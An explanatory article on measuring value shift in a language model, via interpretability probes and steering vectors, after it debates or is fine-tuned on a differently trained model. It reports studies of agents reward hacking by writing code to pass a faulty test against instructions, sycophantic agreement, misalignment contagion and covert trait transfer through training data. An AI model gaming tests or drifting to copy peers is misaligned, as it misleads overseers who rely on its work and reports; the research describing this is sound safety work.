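# Using interpretability probes to track value shift in a language model after it interacts with a differently trained model

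## How one language model can change another, and where the change would be stored

Tracking value shift with interpretability probes means measuring the numbers a language model computes, as well as reading its answers, to look for a change in what it favours. The shift in question would follow contact with another model that developers trained towards different values. A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next fragment, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and turn down some requests. This further training also makes it lean one way or the other on matters where people disagree, whether or not the developers intend it.

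Language models now receive a good deal of text generated by other models, both in conversations where they debate or collaborate and in training data produced by older models. Either kind of exposure might change the receiving model. Where the change would be stored, and so where a researcher should look for it, depends on how that model is built.

### Activations, weights and fine-tuning

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has two parts, attention and a small neural network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. The MLP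 then processes each token's vector separately.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token as a residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After layer *n* the vector is simply a sum:

*h* = *e* + *a*₁ + *m*₁ + … + *a*ₙ + *m*ₙ

Here *e* is the token's starting vector, and *a* and *m* are the vectors that attention and the MLP add at each layer. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

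The vector at one layer and one token is called an activation. Its length depends on the model: 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in two larger Qwen models, all studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Activations also depend on the text. The word "compulsory" produces different vectors in a sentence about school and a sentence about bicycle helmets, because attention brings in information from the surrounding text.

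A model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer turns its input into its output. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever text the model reads. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. For each token in that text, it takes the probability *p* that the model gave to that token, given the text before it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce −log *p*. Over thousands of documents, this makes the model more likely to produce similar text.

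Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which reduces this burden by freezing the original weights and training small extra matrices beside them. A layer with the weight matrix *W* then uses *W* + *UV*, where *U* and *V* are the added matrices. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, *U* is 4,096 by 8 and *V* is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 numbers. For GPT-3, the method can cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000. It also helps anyone studying what fine-tuning did, because the whole change lies in the added matrices and deleting them restores the original model.

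### Concepts as directions

A vector of 4,096 numbers picks out a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that some concepts correspond to directions in that space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, for which a layer's activation *h* might lie far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak". How far it lies along a direction *v* is its projection, the dot product *h*·*v*, which is the sum of the products of each pair of corresponding numbers in the two vectors. An older example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step in the space changed the gender of a word.

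*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which models represent every feature as a direction, from a weak form, in which they represent some features this way. The strong form is false, because several models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction can capture. Many cases support the weak form, including the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, and liberal versus conservative political perspective. Political perspective, which was studied in three models of about seven billion weights each, comes closest to a value, though it is a cluster of many values.

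The weak form is also hard to refute, since any feature that fails the test can be counted as one of the nonlinear ones. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that such a claim is definite only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. A model trained on the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were right only 62–75% of the time when classifying the stone on a square as black or white, but 99% of the time when classifying it as "mine" or "yours". A researcher looking for a direction for "individual autonomy" faces a harder version of this problem, because nobody knows in advance whether the model represents moral questions using distinctions that match the English word.

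### Same base or different base

Suppose that two models, A and B, begin as copies of one base model. A developer fine-tunes A on text that favours individual autonomy and B on text that favours conformity to rules. This contrast is standard in Schwartz's theory of basic values, which arranges ten values in a circle with conflicting ones on opposite sides. The fine-tuning is also realistic, since *Model vs. User* (2026) cites several studies in which training on text annotated with Schwartz's values moved models towards a chosen profile. Similar differences also arise unplanned. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that, in debates over moral dilemmas, a GPT model leaned on personal autonomy, consent and honest communication more than its opponents did.

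B might instead come from a different base, trained from scratch by another company. The two kinds of partner could be hard to tell apart in conversation, but they are very different for anyone comparing activations, because each training run produces its own arrangement of numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with all the matrices that touch it, without changing the model's behavior. Sweeney (2026) notes in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that coordinate 17 in one model can be minus coordinate 203 in another while both compute the same function. One can still compute a dot product after copying a direction number for number between unrelated models, but the result is meaningless. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) therefore argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that anyone who compares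 representations has to say which differences are only differences of description.

A shared base removes most of this difficulty. Sweeney found that models descended from one base kept 96–100% of their coordinates in place, whereas only 0.5–3.1% of coordinates in separately trained models had a match that held across different prompts. Directions can still turn, however, and when Tsatsos compared four base models with their fine-tuned successors, the direction separating unsafe from safe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. A linear probe (a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations) still worked almost as well on the successors as on the base it came from. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random unsafe request above a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set. The probe predicted harmfulness, which is easier to define than a preference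 for autonomy, so the result is encouraging for values but doesn't establish that probes for them would transfer as well.

A probe's accuracy can also depend on the position in the text where it is applied. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether probes for a text's authorship carry over between base models and their post-trained versions. The probes carried over with little loss when applied at the tokens of the text itself. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes fitted to the post-trained version did worse than the corresponding base-model probes in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts.

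When the bases differ, researchers have to fit a translation between the two models' activations. They run both models on the same neutral sentences and find the matrix *M* and offset *b* that best satisfy *h*(B) ≈ *M* *h*(A) + *b*. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this among a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance after translation. Steering vectors, which push a model's behaviour towards a trait when added to its activations, generally lost more. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, had earlier transferred steering vectors that control the language of a reply between two sizes of Gemma. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Translation also adds error, which could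 easily hide a small shift in values.

These problems don't affect the simplest comparison, which is between A and its own earlier state. B's activations are needed only to test whether A has moved towards B in particular. That is a good reason to begin with two models that share a base.

### The context and the weights

Suppose A and B now debate policy for 20 turns, starting with whether a city should make bicycle helmets compulsory. B's arguments reach A as tokens in its context, the text a model uses to compute the next token. A's weights turn those tokens into activations, and its attention layers carry information from them to the positions where A composes its reply. The weights don't change during the debate, so any influence B has had is stored in the transcript and in what A computes from it, such as the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for attention. *When Thoughts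 Become Memory* (2026) describes this as a state that the frozen model computes afresh, in contrast to what fine-tuning writes into the weights. A new conversation that doesn't include the transcript therefore starts without B's influence.

The influence can be large even though it is temporary. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models from different families debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. The rate at which stated positions shifted was 54.7% for GPT-5, 44.4% for DeepSeek V3.1, and about 25% for Claude-4-Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary exchanges, because the opponents were trying to win and the researchers picked safety questions on which the models disagreed. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) studied simulated societies of agents with assigned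 personas and found value drift in only 0.8% to 6.4% of personas, depending on the model and the criterion. It measured drift from each persona's first two conversations, so it missed any change before then.

A model's representations can change without a live partner. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed finished scripts to a Gemma model that had not written them, and the model's internal representation of the disputed claims changed much as it did in a live conversation. For A, "interacting with B" during a debate means having B's text, and the replies to it, in the context.

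In a second version of the example, a developer fine-tunes A on text that B wrote instead of having the two models debate. Each training step adjusts A's weights to make B's choice of words a little more probable. The effect remains in every later conversation, even with an empty context. It can be measured by giving the old A and the new A the same prompt and subtracting one model's activation from the other's. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, took such differences for models fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA on 10,000 outputs of a "teacher" model that had been instructed to love a particular animal. During training, the difference came to point in much the same direction as the shift those instructions had caused in the teacher's activations.

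The teacher's outputs in that experiment were strings of numbers. Transfer of a trait through unrelated data is called subliminal learning. It is strongest between copies of one model, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports weaker transfer between models that share neither starting weights nor architecture.

Training on another model's output is common. Tsatsos calls it the usual way of making small reasoning models, and the DeepSeek models in that study had each learned from about 800,000 samples that a larger model helped to produce. The same text can also reach A by both routes, since a debate in its context today may be part of its training data next year.

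### Why the answers may not be enough

Different behavioural tests can give different results, so asking A about helmets again may not show how much it has changed. Geng and colleagues measured both what models said they believed and which actions they chose in tasks that implied a stance. After debates, GPT-5 had shifted more in its statements (54.7%) than in its actions (40.6%), while Claude-4-Sonnet had shifted far more in its actions (40.0%) than in its statements (24.9%). Asking Claude only for its opinion would therefore have underestimated the change. The researchers add that neither measure necessarily matches what the model represents internally, which they did not examine.

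*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides more direct evidence that activations can contain information missing from a model's answers. The experimenters took 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice, or number strings from a cat-loving teacher model. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the differences between their activations at the first five tokens. An automated investigator given these differences was more than twice as successful at identifying the broad subject of the fine-tuning as investigators that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as successful at identifying the details.

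The traces were easy to read partly because the training data was so uniform, and mixing in ordinary text removed most of them. Fine-tuning A on B's varied writing would probably leave fainter traces. The traces also showed what the training text was about, which does not establish what the model now favours.

That second caution applies even more strongly to the debate. A probe that detects a feature shows that the information is present in the activations. As Lee and colleagues stress, showing that the model uses that information requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activation and checking whether the output changes too. By turn 20, A's activations are bound to contain a lot of information about conformity to rules, because B has been arguing for it and A has to represent B's arguments to answer them.

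## What would count as a change of values

By the end of the helmet debate, A has processed a lot of text in favour of following rules. To find out whether A now favours rules more than before, a researcher needs a testable definition of "value" for language models and a way to separate a change of values from the other changes a debate can cause.

### Values as priorities

Psychologists usually treat a value as a broad goal that a person applies in many situations. Shalom Schwartz writes in *Understanding values* that values "transcend specific actions and situations", which separates them from attitudes and norms. He adds that people rank their values. Most people want both freedom and order, so they differ mainly in which one they give up when they can't have both. A view on bicycle helmets alone is an attitude, but siding with individual choice on helmets, school uniforms, vaccination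 and building permits would be evidence of a value.

This idea can be applied to a language model without assuming that it has goals or feelings. A model's value is a tendency to favour one consideration over competing ones across many questions, and its strength is an average score over those questions. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) built such a test for 56 values. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each value, some framed in its favour and some against. A second language model grades each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorses the value, with the scale inverted for questions framed against it. The mean of the ten grades is the tested model's score for that value. Because of the inversion, a model that says yes to everything scores nearer the middle of the scale than the top.

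A model can score highly on all 56 values, but those scores reveal little about its priorities. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) instead uses Q-sorts, in which humans and models rank statements under the same constraint, so placing one statement higher means placing another lower.

The 56 values come from Schwartz's original survey. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries answered its 56 items, and Schwartz identified ten basic values from the results. They form a circle with two pairs of opposing regions:

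| Region | Values in it | Opposite region |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. The borders between neighbouring values are somewhat arbitrary, like those on a colour wheel, and a later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 values.

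Opposite values conflict because they often motivate different actions, not because they contradict each other logically. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues give the example of an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. Complying serves conformity and security, while refusing serves self-direction. Someone who came to care more about both sides would face this conflict repeatedly, so the researchers expected values to change in an organised way. Four studies that followed people over time, one of them with 811 high-school students in and around Germany, supported this. When one value became more important to a person, neighbouring values rose slightly and opposite values fell.

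If contact with B has shifted A's values toward conformity, A's scores for security and tradition should also rise a little and its score for self-direction should fall, even on subjects the debate didn't cover. A rise in conformity alone would suggest a narrower change.

Models may not share the human pattern. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived a set of values from models' own answers and compared it with Schwartz's. Its "rule-following" factor correlated positively with security (0.62) and conformity (0.42) and negatively with self-direction (−0.36), much as the circle predicts. Its "rationality" factor correlated below 0.5 with all ten of Schwartz's values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found that activation directions for the ten values formed clusters resembling Schwartz's regions, with two dimensions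 accounting for 72.5% of the variation among them. The circle is therefore a reasonable guide to what a shift should look like, but a change that doesn't follow it could still be real.

### Other changes that look like a value shift

A value shift is a change in what a model favours that holds across situations. If model A gives more answers in favour of compulsory rules after debating model B, a value shift is only one possible explanation.

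A may be repeating B's opinions without adopting them. Liu and colleagues cite several studies of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. A sycophantic model would change sides again if its next partner expressed the opposite view. Test questions should therefore come from someone who has expressed no opinion, and preferably be asked outside the exchange with B.

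A may also be playing a role. If the debate's instructions cast A as a road-safety officer, A will argue for rules to fit the role. This effect lasts only while the context assigns the role, but it can be strong enough to reverse how the model represents a claim internally.

New facts can also change a model's answer without changing its values. Suppose B cites accident figures that A did not have. A might then support compulsory helmets while giving injuries and personal freedom the same weight as before. Researchers can check this by giving another copy of A the figures without B's arguments, or by asking A about cases where the figures are irrelevant.

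Model A, the one being tracked, computes its replies from a context full of phrases from model B, the differently trained one. It may therefore start writing about "shared responsibility" while still defending its original position. This is a particular problem for measures based on wording or activations, which could register the borrowed phrases as a change of values.

### Two formulas

With fixed weights, the shift is the difference between A's average score after talking to B and its average score after reading a control text:

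Δ(context) = (1/*N*) Σ *s*(*q* | *T*) − (1/*N*) Σ *s*(*q* | *C*)

*N* is the number of test questions, and Σ adds up the scores for all of them. *s*(*q* | *T*) is the score of A's answer to question *q* when *T*, the transcript of its conversation with B, is in the context. *s*(*q* | *C*) is the score for the same question when the context contains *C*, a control text that resembles the transcript as closely as possible but doesn't involve B.

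Suppose A scores 4.0 for conformity with an empty context, 5.4 after the control text and 6.1 after the debate. The shift is 0.7, the difference between the last two scores. A before-and-after comparison would give 2.1, but two-thirds of that would come from reading any long discussion of the subject.

When fine-tuning has changed the weights, the comparison is between two versions of the model:

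Δ(weights) = (1/*N*) Σ *s*(new)(*q*) − (1/*N*) Σ *s*(old)(*q*)

Here *s*(new)(*q*) and *s*(old)(*q*) are the scores of the fine-tuned and original models' answers to *q*. Both models receive the same questions with nothing else in the context, so any difference beyond random variation comes from the weights. That difference is the total effect of the fine-tuning. To attribute it to B, a researcher would also have to train a copy of A on similar text from another source.

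Neither formula necessarily measures a value shift. If all *N* questions are about helmets, both formulas measure only a change of attitude towards helmets. The questions have to cover many subjects and reduce the influence of flattery, role-play, new facts and borrowed wording.

### What conversation does to models' answers

Several recent studies have measured how much a model's answers change after it interacts with other models. The other models in these studies differed mainly in their instructions or in opinions that the experimenters had fixed, so the results are indirect evidence about the effect of interacting with a differently trained model.

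*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) shows the need for a control most clearly. It describes a simulation in which 50 agents, all running Llama 3.2-8B, discussed a policy for ten rounds. Each agent gave an opinion from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) with a short justification, read everyone else's, and could then move by one step. Between zero and ten agents were "biased", with an opinion fixed at +2. The rest were neutral agents, which began at −1, 0 or +1. The researchers ran each version 15 times and averaged how far the neutral agents had moved.

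| Topic | Shift with no biased agents | Shift with ten biased agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 1.49 | 1.47 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.91 | 1.13 |
| Action on climate change | 0.77 | 1.92 | 1.15 |

On three of the four topics, the neutral agents moved towards agreement even without exposure to biased agents. AI safety regulation has the smallest shift after exposure to biased agents, but the largest after subtracting the control shift. The scale exaggerates this reversal somewhat, because neutral agents start at about 0 on average and can't go above +2, so they had almost no room left to move on the other topics.

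Berjawi and colleagues also compared the wording of the justifications by turning each text into a vector and measuring the angles between vectors. The neutral agents' justifications became more like the biased agents' as the number of biased agents grew. Similarity was highest with ten biased agents, but it had already begun to rise substantially with four to six, even on topics where the researchers call the shift in opinion moderate. They conclude that agents adopt the biased group's language more fully than its position, so anyone who monitors only the text would overestimate how much the agents agree.

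Probes could plausibly pick up the same borrowed language, but the evidence for that borrowing is weaker than the evidence that opinions moved. Text similarity and steps on an opinion scale have no common unit, so it is hard to say whether wording or opinions changed more. With four biased agents, the average opinion had already moved by about 1.5 points on vaccines and immigration, which is more than a moderate shift. Similarity was measured only in the last round, so it is unclear whether the wording changed before the opinions did.

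In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions unrelated to the task they had just done. Three copies of a model played five rounds of a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if they cooperate. Before and after the game, the researchers asked one player yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, including agreeableness and Machiavellianism. The score for each trait is the share of answers that match it. In some games, all three players had the same neutral instructions. In others, the researchers told one opponent to value the well-being of others and the second to win by any means, lying if necessary.

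Llama-3.3-70B's scores on four antisocial traits rose by 0.06 to 0.17 after games with neutral opponents and by 0.31 to 0.38 after games with the mixed opponents. The neutral games are an approximate control, and subtracting the increases that followed them leaves an average rise of about 0.25 that depends on who the other players were. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the same subtraction leaves about 0.09. The other two models hardly responded to the change of opponents, and Qwen2.5-72B mostly became less antisocial in both settings. The reported "misalignment contagion" therefore depends heavily on the model.

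Part of Llama's change may come from the role it was given, since every player's instructions began by describing it as a competitive game player. Repeating the instructions before every turn raised the increases to between 0.37 and 0.46. Adding statements that the model had agreed with before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness, reduced the increases to between 0.01 and 0.20. If a sentence or two in the prompt can remove most of a change, the change may only have been a style of play. Chang and colleagues leave open whether interventions like theirs alter what a model fundamentally favours or only its surface strategy.

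ValueFlow measures how strongly a model responds to its peers, value by value. A target agent reads five other agents' answers to a question and then gives its own. The experimenters prompt some of the five to endorse or reject the value as strongly as possible, and vary the mix. They then fit a straight line:

*y* = *βx* + *c*

In the equation *y* = *c* + *βx*, *x* is the average score of the answers that the target has read, *y* is the score of the target's own answer, and *c* is a constant. The slope *β* is the target's susceptibility. If *β* is 0.5, the target's own answer scores half a point higher when the answers it reads score one point higher on average.

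Averaged over the 56 values, *β* was 0.61 for Gemma3-27B, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B. It also varied widely between values. Qwen was easiest to move on values such as preserving one's public image and hardest to move on self-transcendence, where *β* averaged 0.45. When one layer of agents passed its answers to the next, an injected bias lasted through several layers for the values with the highest *β* and faded quickly for those with the lowest.

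In one experiment, Qwen moved further after reading five varied answers than after reading five similar ones with about the same average score. This is some evidence against mere copying, since repeated wording should be easier to copy, but it doesn't rule copying out, because the target model answers the same questions as its peers. Sycophancy would also raise *β*. Liu and colleagues say that they measure expressed values, and that connecting these to a model's internal representations is a separate, open problem.

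All of these experiments apply pressure on purpose. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* looked at more ordinary conversations and found low rates of drift among individual agents, even though the population as a whole changed a lot. The experimenters took 1,238 personas from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and had three models play them in 3,895 conversations. Each persona took part in about six conversations and kept a summary of each as a memory for later ones. Another model then rated the personas on two scales, from traditional to secular and from survival (an emphasis on material security) to self-expression.

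At the start, 10.3% of the assigned profiles were both traditional and survival-oriented. By the end, that share had risen to 18.4% with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 39.2% with Gemma-4-E4B. The share of personas in the middle of both scales fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%, depending on the model. Yet at most 6.4% of personas drifted in any model.

The two results are compatible because the drift rates are measured against each persona's first two conversations, and the population figures against the assigned profiles. More than half of the personas didn't express their assigned values in those first conversations, so most of the distortion was probably there from the start and was more a failure to play the role than a change of values. In a smaller test with 82 personas, removing details such as age, job and religion raised the share of GPT-4o's personas that matched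 their assigned values from 44% to 71%. Instructing a model to hold a value evidently doesn't guarantee that it will express it, so the values A and B express need to be measured before they exchange any messages.

### Whether a temporary change counts

The largest of these studies, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), also tested how long an influence lasts. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study included 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and was told not to bypass tests or write code for specific test inputs. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

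Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. In networks of 256 agents with no such marks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

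New information could explain much of this behavior, and an agent might still care about the rule as much as before. Agents could infer from the "accepted" mark that cheating would go unpunished. When they read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. They could also learn how to cheat from the teammate's code, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every example they saw.

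Vaid also applied a probe for permission to Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 is the reading for an agent working alone and 1 is the reading for an agent told that cheating is allowed. The average was 0.49 for agents that saw the accepted cheat and 0.35 for agents that saw the same cheat without a mark. This is consistent with the mark acting as permission, but the confidence intervals overlap considerably. The probe also measures a representation of permission, which is not a value.

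Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When this problem came in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the influence disappeared when the transcript was removed.

This is expected when the weights are fixed, because without the transcript A is identical to its earlier self. B's influence can outlast the conversation only if someone saves part of the conversation as notes that A reads later, or trains A on it. Vaid says an important open problem is whether a cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set causes lasting misalignment.

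There is a good case for not calling such a temporary change a value shift, because values are supposed to hold across situations and this change ends with the conversation. *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues) distinguishes value traits, which guide people's behaviour over time and across situations, from value states, which guide what they do at a given moment. In those terms, B has changed A's value state but not its value traits. One could even say that A hasn't changed at all, since the original A would have given the same answers if given the transcript.

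One argument for counting a temporary shift as a change of values is that human values also shift with circumstances and then return. Bardi and colleagues cite a study in which security became more important to people after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later fell back to its earlier level, and they still treat this as a change of values. Human values also change without such shocks. In groups with no particular life changes, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores was about 0.90 after a month and 0.60 after two years. A more practical argument is that an AI agent may do a whole job within one context, and if B's priorities change there, the change affects every decision in that job. It makes little difference to the person relying on the work that a new conversation would start afresh.

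Separating how widely a change applies from how long it lasts makes the disagreement easier to handle. A change that affects A's answers on many unrelated subjects while the transcript is present can reasonably be called a temporary value shift. If such a change remains when the context is empty, it is a lasting value shift, and if there are also no saved notes, it requires a change in the weights. A change limited to the subject of the debate is neither, however long it lasts. ValueFlow and the simulation by Berjawi and colleagues do not meet this standard, because they scored agents on the questions their peers had just answered. Chang and colleagues come closer by asking about general traits. Vaid also comes closer by using a second problem, although it was another programming task with the same kind of faulty test.

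## Reading a value from activations: linear probes and steering-vector projections

Both formulas for a value shift average a score over many test questions. A researcher can compute this score from model A's answers or from its activations while it processes the questions. One common way to score activations is to train a linear probe to distinguish text that endorses a value from text that rejects it. Another is to average the activations for each kind of text and subtract one average from the other, which gives a steering vector. Both methods produce a direction for the value and a number for how far an activation lies along it. The example here is autonomy, which is close to Schwartz's self-direction.

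### Writing the examples

Both methods start from labelled texts, preferably in pairs. One pair might be "Dana decided for herself whether to wear a helmet, whatever the city advised" and "Dana wore a helmet because the city advised it, whatever she thought herself". The sentences share a person, a subject and most of their words, so they differ mainly in the value they express.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, showed that unpaired texts can confuse a value with a topic. Their method, ConVA, finds directions for Schwartz's ten values. When they asked GPT-4o for texts that did and did not express "security", the two groups shared only three of their 25 most frequent words. The positive texts kept mentioning things that were "online", "digital" or "financial", so a classifier trained on them would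 partly detect talk about computers and money. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text to express the opposite value while keeping the scene, pronouns and sentence structure, which raised the overlap to 17 of 25 words. Three people checked 200 of the resulting texts and judged 95–99% of them suitable, and 100 pairs per value were enough.

Pairing doesn't remove every confound. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The two names in such a true statement are also closely associated, so a probe could detect association instead of truth. Adding negated statements breaks this link, because "Paris is not in Japan" is true although the names have little to do with each other. Texts for an autonomy probe should likewise include some that endorse autonomy but mention rules, and some that reject it but mention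 freedom.

The negative texts also determine what the direction measures. Jin and colleagues used texts that express the opposite value. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) used value-neutral answers, and *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang et al., 2026) used sentences unrelated to the value. A probe trained on unrelated negatives measures whether autonomy is under discussion. Its reading would rise during a debate about helmets whichever side A took, so a study of value shift needs negatives that reject the value.

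### Choosing a layer and a token

The researcher runs A on every text and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. Marks and Tegmark chose the layer and token by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in a false statement, replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a prompt ending in a true statement, and recorded how much the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" changed. Replacing activations at the end of the statement, including at its closing punctuation, had a strong effect, so they took their readings at the full stop. Readings at the last word sometimes reflected the word itself, so that all statements ending in "China" were close together whether or not they were true.

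Researchers usually choose a layer by comparing how well a direction separates the labels at each one. Zhang and colleagues got the best results from middle layers, such as layer 14 of 32 in Llama3-8B. In *Model vs. User*, the best layer was layer 30 of the similar Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different texts, and one averaged over all tokens while the other used only the last, so there is probably no single best layer for values. Picking the layer with the highest score also inflates that score, so a fair estimate needs texts that were not used for training or for choosing the layer.

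### Fitting a probe or subtracting the means

A probe's score for an activation *h* is the dot product of *h* with a vector of weights *w*, plus a constant *b*:

*s*(*h*) = *w*·*h* + *b*

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit it, converts this score into a probability that the text endorses autonomy:

*p*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*h*)))

Each text has a label *y*, which is 1 for endorsing and 0 for rejecting. Training searches for the *w* and *b* that minimise

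−(1/*n*) Σ [*y* log *p*(*h*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*(*h*))] + λ‖*w*‖²

The sum is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The last term, known as regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. This penalty is needed because activations have so many dimensions. With 200 texts and 4,096 weights, a probe can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

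Researchers often rescale each component to mean 0 and variance 1 before fitting the probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with λ = 10. According to *Refit the Probe* (2026), researchers must then divide each learned weight by its component's standard deviation before using the weights as a direction in the original activations.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain more precisely what goes wrong without a penalty. They studied probes that predict a number instead of a yes-or-no label, fitted by least squares. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight of such a probe is

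weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/*n*)

If the penalty λ is 0 and the activations barely vary along a direction, the denominator is tiny, so even a small accidental covariance produces a very large weight. To test the consequences, Emneby and colleagues predicted people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations. The unpenalised probe had a much smaller error on its own training data than a penalised one (0.067 against 0.25). They then replaced one person's coordinate along the probe's direction with that of a second person born in a different decade. With the unpenalised direction, the model's stated decade was no closer to the second person's than if nothing had been replaced (an error of 13.7). The penalised direction reduced the error to 7.1. They therefore recommend choosing λ by the effect of such interventions instead of by predictive accuracy.

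The alternative needs no training. It subtracts the mean activation of the rejecting texts from that of the endorsing texts:

*v* = *μ*(endorsing) − *μ*(rejecting)

The score is the projection *h*·*v* / ‖*v*‖, where *h* is the activation being scored and *v* is the steering vector. The steering vector is the average difference between the model's activations on paired texts that contrast in the value being measured. Subtracting cancels whatever the two texts in a pair have in common. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which used such vectors to steer behaviour, recommends hundreds of varied pairs to reduce the remaining noise.

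The probe and the difference of means give the same direction when the penalty λ is very large. Emneby and colleagues show that the probe's weights then become proportional to the covariance between the activations and the target. For a yes-or-no label, this covariance is the difference of means multiplied by a constant. λ therefore controls how far the probe can depart from the difference of means to separate the labels better.

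### A worked example

Suppose that activations had only two components, *x* and *y*, and that A produced these invented values for four pairs of texts:

| Subject | Endorsing text | Rejecting text | Projections | Probe scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmets | (7, 5) | (4, 5) | 7 and 4 | 16 and 7 |
| School uniforms | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | 3 and 0 | 8 and −1 |
| Vaccination | (6, 2) | (3, 2) | 6 and 3 | 16 and 7 |
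| Building permits | (4, 4) | (1, 4) | 4 and 1 | 8 and −1 |

The means are (5, 3) and (2, 3), so the difference of means is (3, 0) and the projection is *x*. Logistic regression with almost no penalty instead finds the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups, here (3, −1), so the probe score is 3*x* − *y* plus a constant.

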